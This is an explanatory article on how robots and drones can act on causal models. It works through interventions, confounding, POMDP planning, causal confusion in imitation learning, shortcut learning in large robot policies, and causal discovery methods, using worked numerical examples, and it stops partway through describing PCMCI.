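# Robots and drones that act on causal models, and how their safety can be assured

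## What is a causal model, and how can a robot act on one?

A causal model describes which variables in a system influence which others, and how. An ordinary statistical model records only which values tend to occur together. That is often enough for predicting what a system will do without acting on it, but it may not be enough for a robot, because each command the robot sends to its wheels, arm or rotors changes the situation it was forecasting.

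Statisticians and economists have worked with causal models for decades, and roboticists started later. In *The relevance of causation in robotics*, Hellström (2021) found that several standard robotics problems rest on causal assumptions, but that very few published papers in the field mentioned causation. Explicit causal models have since appeared in robots. In *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, Cannizzaro (2025) uses them for navigation, stacking blocks and explaining why a stack fell over.

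Safety engineers also use causal models to analyse how a robot could hurt someone. These models are separate from the robot, which may not contain a causal model itself.

### Graphs and equations

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its direct effect. For example, a graph for an imaginary inspection drone that works out its position from camera images could have three variables: the wind (strong or calm), the speed (slow or fast), and whether the drone loses track of its position during the flight. An arrow runs from wind to loss of position because gusts shake the camera, and another runs from speed to loss of position because fast flight blurs the images. A third arrow runs from wind to speed because the pilots who flew the drone in the past slowed down in strong wind. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another.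 No arrow runs from speed to wind, for instance, because flying fast does not change the weather.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over everything left out. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts: background variables U, which factors outside the model determine; the modelled variables V; a set of functions F, one for each variable in V; and a probability distribution P(U). For the drone the functions look like this:

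wind := f₁(u₁)

speed := f₂(wind, u₂)

loss := f₃(wind, speed, u₃)

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, not the other way round. The term u₂ stands for other influences on the pilot's choice, such as a tight schedule, and u₃ for things like glare or featureless ground. A simpler version, the causal Bayesian network, keeps the graph but gives each variable a table of probabilities instead of an equation. These graphs contain no loops, so to represent how a robot and its surroundings affect each other, modellers give each variable a separate copy for each moment, with arrows running forward in time.

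### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into three kinds, which Bareinboim and colleagues label seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is what fraction of past flights that went fast lost position. This is written P(y | x), the probability of outcome y in cases where x happened. A question about doing is what fraction of flights would lose position if somebody set the speed to fast every time, written P(y | do(x)). Imagining concerns a single case that is already over, such as whether a flight that went fast and lost its position would have kept it at low speed. A claim about what would have happened is called a counterfactual. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), questions about doing are typically about the future and counterfactual questions about the past.

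Cannizzaro gives three example questions for a robot arm that builds a tower of blocks. Given a noisy camera image, how likely is the current tower to be stable? What would happen if the robot put the next block in a certain place? After a collapse, would the tower have stood if the top block had gone somewhere else?

The "do" in the second kind of question refers to an intervention, written do(X = x), which sets the variable X from outside and so cuts its link to its usual causes. An intervention replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves every other equation alone. In the graph, it removes the arrows that point into X. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, contrast this with conditioning, which only narrows attention to some of the cases and changes nothing in the system. In their example, ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot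 weather raises both. A day with low sales is therefore probably a day with little crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not change the crime rate.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, observational data are not enough to answer every question about interventions, and data from interventions are not enough to answer every counterfactual question. In their example of an invented drug, 74% of patients who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. The observed figures differ from these because some patients have a natural resistance to the disease. These patients develop the symptom that leads doctors to prescribe the drug, and they are the only ones it helps. The counterfactuals show that the doctors chose their patients rather well, which the averages for the whole population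 hide. About 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with the drug. Working out what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment requires the model's full equations, including the noise terms, and a causal Bayesian network does not have them.

The scheme is still in use. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) reprints the three levels in a table that matches them with branches of machine learning. The table pairs seeing with supervised and unsupervised learning, and doing with the trial-and-error problems known as multi-armed bandits, but it lists nothing for imagining.

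### The drone in the wind

Suppose the wind is strong on 30% of the drone's flights. The pilots flew fast on 20% of windy flights and on 80% of calm ones. In calm air the drone lost its position on 1% of slow flights and 2% of fast ones; in strong wind, on 10% of slow flights and 30% of fast ones. Over 10,000 flights the log would look like this:

| Wind | Speed | Flights | Position lost | Rate |
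|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Slow | 1,400 | 14 | 1% |
| Calm | Fast | 5,600 | 112 | 2% |
| Strong | Slow | 2,400 | 240 | 10% |
| Strong | Fast | 600 | 180 | 30% |

We first answer the question about seeing by comparing the loss rates of fast and slow flights. Of the 5,600 + 600 = 6,200 fast flights, 112 + 180 = 292 ended in a loss, or 4.7%. Of the 1,400 + 2,400 = 3,800 slow flights, 14 + 240 = 254 did, or 6.7%. Anyone who ignored the wind column would conclude that fast flight is safer.

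Now the question about doing. Wind is a confounder here, a common cause of the action and its outcome, which makes their correlation differ from the action's effect. The remedy is adjustment: work out the loss rate separately for each kind of wind, then average over how often each kind of wind occurs overall. With x for the speed, y for a loss and z for the wind, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

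where Σ_z means a sum over the values of z. For the drone:

P(loss | do(fast)) = 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.090 + 0.014 = 10.4%

P(loss | do(slow)) = 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.030 + 0.007 = 3.7%

If the drone chose its speed regardless of the wind, fast flight would lose it nearly three times as often as slow flight.

The order reverses because of the weights. Ordinary conditioning is also an average over the two kinds of wind, but a differently weighted one:

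P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The last factor is now P(z | x), the share of flights at speed x that were made in wind z. Under 10% of the fast flights (600 of 6,200) were in strong wind, compared with 63% of the slow ones (2,400 of 3,800). So the 4.7% for fast flight mostly reflects calm air, while the 6.7% for slow flight mostly reflects strong wind. Slow flight looks worse because the pilots sensibly slowed down when the wind was strong.

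Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use the graph to justify the change of weights. Erasing the arrow from wind to speed does not change the weather, so the share of flights in strong wind stays at 30%. It also does not change how wind and speed together produce a loss, so the four rates in the table stay the same. Without the arrow, speed carries no information about wind, so the share of strong wind among fast flights is also 30%. The rule for averaging over cases therefore uses P(z) instead of P(z | x) as its weights.

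Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) traces the surprise to a sound intuition, which he states as a theorem: if an action makes an event more likely in every subgroup and does not change the subgroups' relative sizes, it must make the event more likely overall. Fast flight raises the risk in both calm air and strong wind, and it does not change the weather, so it must raise the risk overall. The pooled log contradicts this only if one interprets it as showing the effect of speed.

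The same 10,000 rows can support opposite advice under two different graphs. If the table's numbers stay the same but its first column instead records whether the battery was healthy or low by the end of the flight, the arrow runs from speed to battery. Slow flights last longer and drain the battery, and a low battery makes the sensors cut out. No arrow points into speed, so do(fast) removes none, and the pooled rates of 4.7% and 6.7% correctly show that fast flight is safer. Adjusting for the battery would remove the harm that slow flight does by draining it. More rows of the same kind would not show which graph is right. Pearl makes the same point with a drug trial in which the third variable is either the patient's gender or the patient's blood pressure after treatment.

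The back-door criterion is a general test for which variables to adjust for. None of them may be an effect of the action, and together they must block every path between action and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the action. They need not include the confounder itself. If the pilots had set their speed purely by a weather bulletin, a log of the bulletins would be enough, even with no wind gauge on board.

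If the log records neither the wind nor the bulletin, the formula can't be applied. One alternative is to choose the speed by coin toss before each flight, as in a randomised trial. This removes the arrow into speed in the flights themselves rather than only in the diagram, and it would recover the 10.4% and the 3.7% directly. However, the drone would lose its position in about 70 of every 1,000 flights.

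The drone could skip much of this if it had chosen the logged speeds itself. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that a machine learning from its own trial and error has access to whatever prompted its actions. Once it conditions on those prompts, the ordinary conditional probability equals the causal one. The two can differ when the machine learns from the records of someone who saw more than it does, as the drone does with its pilots' log. In their example, a hockey player shoots only when fit and close to goal, and a shot scores only if the player is fit and the goalkeeper is not. A coach who cannot tell which players are fit sees half of the close shots go in. If the coach had ordered every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter would have gone in, because unfit players would have shot too.

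### From a model to an action

A robot seldom knows the state of its surroundings for certain. The standard framework for choosing under that handicap is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023), in *CAR-DESPOT*, define it by six parts: the possible states of the world S; the actions A; a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s; the possible observations Z; an observation function O(s′, a, z), the probability of observing z on arrival; and a reward R. The robot holds a belief b, a probability for every state, and revises it after each action and observation:

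b′(s′) = η O(s′, a, z) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s)

where η scales the results to add up to one. A policy assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy earns the most expected reward over time. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, list applications from navigation and autonomous driving to manipulation. The obstacle was always computation. With two actions and two observations, a plan ten steps deep already has about a million branches. Roboticists long thought the method impractical for that reason, writes Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, until solvers that sample only some of the branches began to give good approximate answers in the 2000s.

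A single choice of speed shows where the loop uses the causal model. Suppose the drone cannot measure wind but has a tilt sensor, which reads high in 80% of strong winds and in 10% of calm conditions. Before take-off, the drone senses a high reading. It then estimates the state, using Bayes' rule to raise the probability of strong wind from 30% to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 77%.

Then the drone predicts the effect of each action, which is its main use of the causal model. The probability of losing the position is 0.77 × 30% + 0.23 × 2%, or about 23.7%, for fast flight and about 8.0% for slow flight. Unlike a pilot's choice of speed, the drone's own choice does not count as evidence about the wind.

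To choose an action, the drone needs a scale of values. Suppose a fast flight earns 6 points for the time saved, and losing position loses 100. Fast flight is then worth 6 − 23.7 = −17.7 points and slow flight −8.0, so the drone flies slowly. After a low reading, the chance of strong wind falls to about 9%, fast flight is worth +1.6 points and slow flight −1.8, and the drone flies fast. Finally, the drone updates its belief with new readings taken during the flight and starts the next turn of the loop from the revised belief. This update also uses the transition function, so an error in the causal model can distort what the robot believes about its surroundings as well as what it does.

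A drone could instead predict from the pilots' log alone, which records the tilt readings but not the wind that the pilots could feel. For flights with a high reading, the log gives a loss rate of 14.9% at high speed and 9.4% at low speed. This difference understates the danger of fast flight, because pilots who flew fast despite a high reading often knew that the air was calm. On the same scale of points, fast flight now scores −8.9 and slow flight −9.4. Fast flight also scores higher after a low reading, so this drone always flies fast and loses its position on 10.4% of flights, compared with 5.5% for the drone that has the same sensor and the causal model.

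The definition of a POMDP doesn't specify where the transition function comes from, and the two drones differ on this point. Cannizzaro and Kunze distinguish P(S′ | A, S), which describes what follows an action when outside influences also affect the choice of action, from P(S′ | do(A = a), S), which describes what follows when the robot picks the action deliberately. A planner needs the second. Cannizzaro and Kunze list wind, slippery ground and magnetic fields as likely hidden confounders for real robots. To estimate the second probability, they assume that a human team first surveys the site with instruments that can measure the hidden variable. For the drone, this would mean carrying a wind gauge on early flights. They also assume that the causal graph is known, which leaves open how a robot would get one. Cannizzaro keeps that assumption in his thesis and warns that mistakes in the graph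 can cause mistakes in predictions and decisions.

### The conditions behind a failure rate

The drone's 3.7% depends on both the site and the drone. At a coastal site with strong wind on 60% of flights, the same formula gives 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 6.4% for slow flight and 18.8% for fast flight. A failure rate therefore means little unless the conditions are stated. Safety engineers call the range of conditions a system is designed and approved for its operational design domain, for instance daylight flights in winds below a stated limit. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a drone flying over a crowd with no estimate of its own position. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

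*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) dates the modern form of the safety case to Kelly's work in the late 1990s. There are now methods for writing safety cases for machines that make their own decisions. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes one of them, SACE, an eight-stage method for autonomous systems whose design domains are complex but known. If the inland drone's safety case relied on the 3.7% figure, it would not apply on the coast, even with the same aircraft, software and causal graph.

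## When does a robot need a causal model rather than a better predictor?

A better predictor would not have helped the drone that learned from its pilots' log. Ten times as many flights would only have made its estimates of the same misleading loss rates more precise. Two further arguments for causal models are that causes tend to work the same way when a robot moves somewhere new, and that any machine able to cope with enough changes must already have learned a causal model. However, robots have become much more capable in the last few years, mostly without an explicit causal graph.

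### Copying the wrong reason

The drone went wrong because the log left out a wind that the pilots could feel, but a learner can also go wrong because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical neural network that learns to drive by copying a person, using a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recorded driving closely by braking whenever the light is on, but this rule fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. With the dashboard covered, the same network drives well.

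In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Causal confusion occurs when it mistakes a correlate of those actions for their cause. De Haan and colleagues tested for this on five standard control problems: a car that must rock its way up a hill, a simulated one-legged hopper and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, except that one version also saw the expert's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. Both versions predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they took control, the version with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other version but played worse.

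An earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game GTA V, showed the same pattern, and de Haan and colleagues reprint its results. The experiment compared a network given the car's recent positions with one that wasn't.

| Input | Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
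| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The better predictor drove about half as far. The spreads for interventions and collisions overlap, so those columns are weaker evidence.

The 2019 paper's remedy is to search over causal graphs. With n input variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes of the expert's action. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any of these sets, with the other inputs blanked out, then tested different sets in the task and kept the one that earned the most reward. On the hill and hopper problems, this search found the true causes within tens of attempts. Another method, which trains a network to match the expert's overall behaviour, needed about 1,500 attempts on the hopper. In two of the three games, the search performed as well as a network that was never given the printed number.

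The distracting input in these tests was added by hand. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticizes such tests as artificial and studies a more natural case, in which a policy sees a series of past observations and learns to repeat its last action. According to Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, one earlier paper attributed the problem not to causal confusion but to feedback, in which a learner's own errors lead it into situations that the expert never demonstrated. Under either explanation, a policy would score well on recorded data but drive badly.

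### Do large robot policies still do this?

Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Despite their size, these models can still learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which three of them were told to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went to pick up a Coke can. They had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded episodes from many separate collections. Each collection has its own tasks and camera positions, so a model can use the look of the scene to predict what the robot is probably supposed to do, and can do well in training without attending to the instruction.

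Xing and colleagues work out how strong this giveaway is. Take two collections with no objects and no viewpoints in common, and suppose that object and viewpoint vary independently within each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence between object and viewpoint in the pooled data is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of objects and viewpoints in both collections. If each collection shows one object from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the dependence is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the object completely. With four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the dependence falls to a third.

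The researchers then tested this on a real arm running π0, a widely used model of this kind. They trained it on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When they swapped the pairing, it succeeded 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, it succeeded 75% of the time and no longer took the shortcut. Adding computer-generated images of each task from the other viewpoint instead raised success to 55%. The experiment was small, with one arm and three objects, but it shows how researchers can use a causal diagnosis to decide which data to collect without giving the robot a causal graph. Variety alone would not have been enough. In a simulated test, success fell to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, each tied to its own task.

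In a broader test, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the simulated table-top tasks in LIBERO, including the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and further tests suggested that the models tended to ignore the instruction. This tendency is stronger evidence of causal confusion than the drop in success, part of which may have occurred because a policy can fail when the camera moves simply because it has never seen such images.

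Scores have since risen. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a recent policy with no extra training scored 80.03% over 10,030 altered tasks, compared with 96.75% on the ordinary ones. Guo, Dong and colleagues got 99.6% from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, through careful prompt wording alone. Results with memory are also encouraging. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave a policy its own past camera frames and joint angles, the kind of input that had produced copycat policies. It handled tasks of up to fifteen minutes without special training against copying. They suggest that the size and variety of the training data may be the reason, but they did not isolate its effect.

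The problem has not gone away, however. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that should pack a burger and then fries, but skip the burger and go straight for the fries, apparently because they do not track which steps are complete. Guo, Dong and colleagues found a case that more data cannot cure. They keep a large policy fixed and train a small network to add a correction, using moments when a human operator takes over. If the policy proposes b and the operator does h, the correction should be h − b. Suppose the small network also receives b as an input. Its error is then

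Δ(b, x) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, x)] − h

where Δ is the correction and x is everything else it sees. The right-hand side is the error of a network that learns the operator's whole action from scratch, so the small network cancels the large policy when it should be building on it. Leaving b out of the input fixed this. On a real socket-insertion task, success rose from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data. The proof is plain algebra with no causal graph in it, although the idea of looking for a misleading input came from the work on causal confusion.

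Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, offer a more explicitly causal repair. Their system computes each movement twice, with and without the instruction, and strengthens the part that the picture alone does not account for. On a real arm, with 100 trials for each of four tasks, they report a gain of 52.3 percentage points in unfamiliar conditions. Their simulated results are less convincing. Their 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus is the best score in their table, but the table omits π0.5, the model they built on. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for plain π0.5. The two papers may have trained the model differently, so the gap does not prove that the repair did harm, but this benchmark gives no sign that it helped.

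### Mechanisms that stay the same

Robots often face a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions they trained in and those they work in. For example, a delivery robot might train in a hospital where cleaners put out a yellow sign whenever they wet the floor. The robot needs one metre to stop on a dry floor and two on a wet one. A predictor trained there can forecast the stopping distance from the sign alone. In a second hospital, where cleaners don't use signs, it will predict a stopping distance of one metre even on a wet floor. A model in which wetness causes the longer stopping distance will still predict two metres, provided that the robot can measure wetness.

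The general idea is that a causal graph splits the joint probability of all the variables into one mechanism for each:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ)

where Π means a product over the variables. If a move to a new site changes one factor, such as how often floors are wet, the robot can replace that factor and keep the rest. This is an assumption about the world, and no theorem guarantees it. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) states it conditionally: if shifts really are interventions in an underlying causal model, an agent that has the model need update only the few mechanisms affected. In its analysis of two-variable systems, the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause.

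The assumption fails in several ways. New tyres or a different floor polish change the stopping mechanism itself. "Wet" may mean a damp film in one hospital and a puddle in another, so the relation between "wet" and stopping distance differs even though the physics is the same. Some changes are hard to describe as interventions, such as the arrival of a variable that the model lacks, or data that include only successful trips. Mechanisms can also switch on and off. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) argues that even subtle changes in the robot's policy or surroundings can alter the causal relations it observes, and proposes a set of graphs with a rule for choosing among them.

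Results from image classification also call for some caution. Researchers have tried for years to train image classifiers to rely on features whose relation to the label stays constant across data sets, using methods such as invariant risk minimisation. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most of these methods did about as well as ordinary training on a hard benchmark. Its own causally guided method did better on almost all of the data sets, so the problem may be how earlier methods carried out the idea rather than the idea itself.

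### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know if it copes with change. They measure coping by regret, the gap between the expected payoff of the agent's decision and that of the best decision available. They prove that if an agent has no regret under a large enough set of shifts, the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the payoff can be reconstructed from its decisions alone.

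The hospital robot can show how this works. Suppose that it has to choose between fast and slow before it can see the next corridor. Fast earns 2 points more than slow on a dry floor and 6 points fewer on a wet one, so fast is the better choice as long as the chance of a wet floor is below 25%. An observer who knows these payoffs, but not how often the floor is wet, tells the robot that somebody will flood the corridor with probability p, and raises p until the robot switches to slow. Suppose that happens at p = 1/6. If q is the usual chance of a wet floor, then

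q + (1 − q) × 1/6 = 1/4

which gives q = 10%. The switching point has revealed how often the floor is wet. The observer can learn about arrows in the same way. Sending in the cleaners will move the switching point, because cleaning wets the floor, whereas putting out a sign will not. The proof repeats this kind of test for each variable upstream of the payoff.

The conditions are demanding:

- The agent must do well under every local intervention, which resets a variable without regard to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions. This covers variables that the agent cannot see.
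- The variables must include all common causes, and the best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred and gets no chance to retrain. Coping with an unannounced shift is harder, so the conclusion holds for that too.
- The decision must not affect the environment through which the payoff arises. This excludes most of what robots do.

The result holds for almost all environments, with some finely balanced exceptions. If the agent has a little regret, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the last condition in the list, extending the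 result to agents that change their surroundings, including those that face the partially observable problems common in robotics.

A companion result concerns new goals in place of new conditions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. A world model is any internal model that predicts how the surroundings will change, and here it means an estimate of P, the probability that an action in one state leads to another. They show how to extract such an estimate from the agent's choices between pairs of goals, with an error of at most

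√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The environment must be finite, fully visible and unchanging, with every state reachable from every other. For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error in estimating a 10% transition probability to 4.5 percentage points. For a 0.1% probability, the limit is about 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable but badly wrong about rare events, which often matter most for safety. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any transition probabilities.

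This second theorem requires less causal knowledge than the first. If two features of the surroundings always change together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which one drives the other, but it needs to know once somebody interferes with one of them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the argument to agents that do well only on average, act partly at random, or see only part of their surroundings. If an agent sees all of its surroundings and choosing an action amounts to an intervention, its choices reveal the effects of its actions but not, in general, the answers to counterfactual questions.

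The theorems do not imply that a robot needs an explicit causal graph. The agent has a causal model only in the sense that someone who could query its policy without limit could work the model out, and Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. A network with billions of unreadable weights could satisfy every condition. Nor do the theorems show that today's robots contain accurate causal models. A policy that fails when somebody moves the camera does not meet the first condition. Robustness also depends on the training data. If the data are compatible with two causal graphs that call for different actions, no training method can guarantee good decisions under both. The theorems are therefore as much an argument for informative data as for explicit models.

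### The case for doing without a graph

Unlike most statisticians, a robot can gather evidence by acting and seeing what follows. As Schulte and Poupart argue, data from its own trials do not mislead it as the pilots' log misled the drone. The search by de Haan and colleagues also depended on the learner's own attempts. However, failed trials can do damage, and trials in one building provide little evidence about one with different floors.

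Other people's records can also be safe to learn from, if they include everything that influenced the logged actions and the predictor uses all of it. *CAG-WAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally. Its robot generates several candidate actions, predicts a video of the future for each, and scores it. In the paper's causal graph, the current observation influences both the action and the future, so the paper calls for adjusting for it. But when the robot chooses, it already has one particular observation, so there are no others to average over. The method then subtracts the predicted score of a future without the action, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't change their ranking. The subtraction does show whether even the best candidate makes matters worse, and the robot uses this to decide when to reconsider.

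Video predictors of this kind are one type of learned world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term now covers everything from physics-like simulators to video generators, and that even a plain policy can be seen as containing an implicit world model. Learned world models are trained on recordings and need no hand-drawn graph. But in tests with *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for comparing them, mild visual changes sharply reduced planning success for most models. Prediction error was a poor guide to which plans would fail, so reducing it may not improve the robot's performance.

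In simulation, *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared two world models that had the same data, but gave only one a graph of which variables affect which. When the models had full observations, the graph made no difference to errors in unfamiliar conditions. When they observed only part of the scene, the graph helped by limiting the spread of errors. It also helped when the layout changed. Learning the causal structure from raw, correlated sensor readings with few interventions was practically impossible. These results support using explicit graphs only where the robot's view is incomplete or its surroundings change, and only if somebody can supply the right graph.

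### A test for a given task

The arguments on both sides come down to a few questions that one can ask about a particular robot and a particular job.

1. Can the robot's choice change what it is predicting? A forecast of when visitors will crowd a corridor needs no causal model if the robot has no influence over visiting hours.
2. Who chose the actions in the data, and what did they know? If the robot chose them, or the log holds everything that guided the choice, a predictor that uses all of this is enough for those conditions. Otherwise somebody must measure what is missing, let the robot run trials of its own, or use a causal model that can make up for the gap.
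3. Does any input reveal the action by some route other than its causes? The way to find out is to break the link, as Xing and colleagues did by swapping viewpoints, and to score the robot on the task itself. Held-out recordings will not expose the fault.
4. What will be different where the robot works? If the training data already vary it independently of the task, more data of the same kind may be the cheaper answer. If nobody can collect such data, a causal model is worth having when its builders can name the mechanism that will change and give evidence that the others will not.
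5. Will anybody need to know what would have happened in one particular case? No predictor of the effects of actions can answer that in general, however accurate it is.

Suppose the hospital robot learns from a log of porters pushing trolleys. The robot's speed affects whether it stops in time, and the porters could see wet patches that the log does not record, so the robot fails the second question. Fitting the trolleys with a floor sensor to record the wet patches would solve this for the first hospital. For the second, the robot would also have to carry the sensor, and the engineers would need braking tests on the new floor to check that the two-metre figure for wet floors still holds.

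## Where does the robot's causal model come from?

The engineers in the second hospital knew before any braking test that a wet floor lengthens the stopping distance, so they could draw that arrow themselves. Other arrows are harder to know, such as how a nearby robot affects a person's walking speed. The number of possible graphs also grows very quickly with the number of variables. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) quotes a formula that gives 25 possible graphs without loops for three variables and about 780 billion for eight.

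General knowledge can greatly reduce this number. Murillo-González and colleagues model a wheeled robot with eight variables: three for its current state (two coordinates and a heading), two for its commands, and three for its state at the next moment. They allow arrows only from the current state and commands to the next state, because causes come before effects. This leaves 5 × 3 = 15 possible arrows, or 2¹⁵ = 32,768 graphs. Choosing among these graphs requires information from people, recorded data, experiments or simulation.

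### Graphs drawn by people

Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, wrote their graph by hand. Their simulated robot crosses a busy junction between two corridors and can flash a light to ask pedestrians to make way. They wanted to know whether the light helps it get through in time. Suitcases sometimes block part of the junction. The robot measures only the width of the gap and cannot tell suitcases from people, so it signals more often when suitcases are there. Suitcases also make the crossing harder whatever the robot does, which makes them a confounder. The 100 simulated crossings came out like this:

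| Junction | Light | Crossings | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suitcases | Off | 52 | 51 |
| No suitcases | On | 19 | 19 |
| Suitcases | Off | 10 | 1 |
| Suitcases | On | 19 | 5 |

After adjustment for suitcases, the light raises the robot's success rate by 6 percentage points, even though overall the robot succeeded in 63% of crossings with the light and 84% without it. This is the same kind of reversal as with the drone in the wind. However, most of the gain comes from the difference between 5 successes in 19 and 1 in 10. If the light were useless, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. Also, the simulated pedestrians always obeyed the light, and real pedestrians would not.

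The hand-drawn graph is also doubtful because it has no arrow from how crowded the junction was before the robot's decision to how crowded it was afterwards. Leaving out that arrow implies that the two readings are unrelated once one knows whether the robot signalled. But when the robot did not signal, it took the readings less than a tenth of a second apart, so they were almost bound to agree. Baldo and colleagues ran an automatic search for the graph that best fitted the data, and the result included the missing arrow. With that arrow, the initial crowd is a second confounder, and adjusting for both confounders puts the gain from the light at 11 points, nearly double the estimate without the arrow.

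Drawing a causal graph also takes some training in causal inference, which many people who know a robot's job well lack. *A Human-Centered Approach for Bootstrapping Causal Graph Creation* (Tram, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2024) describes a way for people to build a graph in augmented reality by choosing variables, linking them and trying out interventions. The early results come from one robot arm that picks up and places objects.

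A language model can do part of the same job. Given a list of variables, it can suggest which might affect others, propose a common cause that the engineers forgot, or rule out implausible arrows, such as one from the floor to the weather. But its suggestions are based on text, not on this robot at this site, and a wrong arrow can sound as plausible as a right one. Engineers can rename or reorder the variables and ask again, to see whether the answer changes. They can then check each missing arrow against the logs, as in the corridor. The logs alone will not expose every mistake, as with the drone's flights, so engineers can settle doubtful cases by experiment.

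### Finding arrows in recorded data

Causal discovery means inferring a causal graph from data, under stated assumptions. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) credits Granger with making the problem widely known for data recorded over time. His approach assumes that causes come before their effects, and it counts one variable as a cause of another if past values of the first improve forecasts of the second. The test can mislead if a third variable drives both.

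Later methods search for a whole causal graph. PCMCI is a family of such methods that researchers have used in climate science, healthcare and robotics. *Experimental Evaluation of ROS-Causal in Real-World Human-Robot Spatial Interaction Scenarios* (Castri, Beraldo and colleagues, 2024) applies PCMCI to a person walking between marked points in a room while a robot drives across their path. It uses three variables: the person's speed, the distance to the next point, and the risk of colliding with the robot.

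1. It lists the candidate causes of each variable, which are all the variables at each earlier time step up to a chosen limit. With three variables and one earlier step, there are nine candidate arrows. Looking back 2.5 seconds at ten readings a second would give 225.
2. It tests whether each candidate is statistically independent of its supposed effect, and removes the arrow if it is.
3. It repeats the tests while holding other candidates fixed. Distance to the next point may be correlated with collision risk only because people slow down as they arrive, and speed affects the risk. If so, the correlation disappears among moments with the same speed, and the method removes the arrow.
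4. It tests the remaining arrows again, this time holding fixed the known causes of both variables. This guards against false links between variables that change slowly, because each closely resembles its own recent past.
5. It points each remaining arrow from the earlier variable to the later one.

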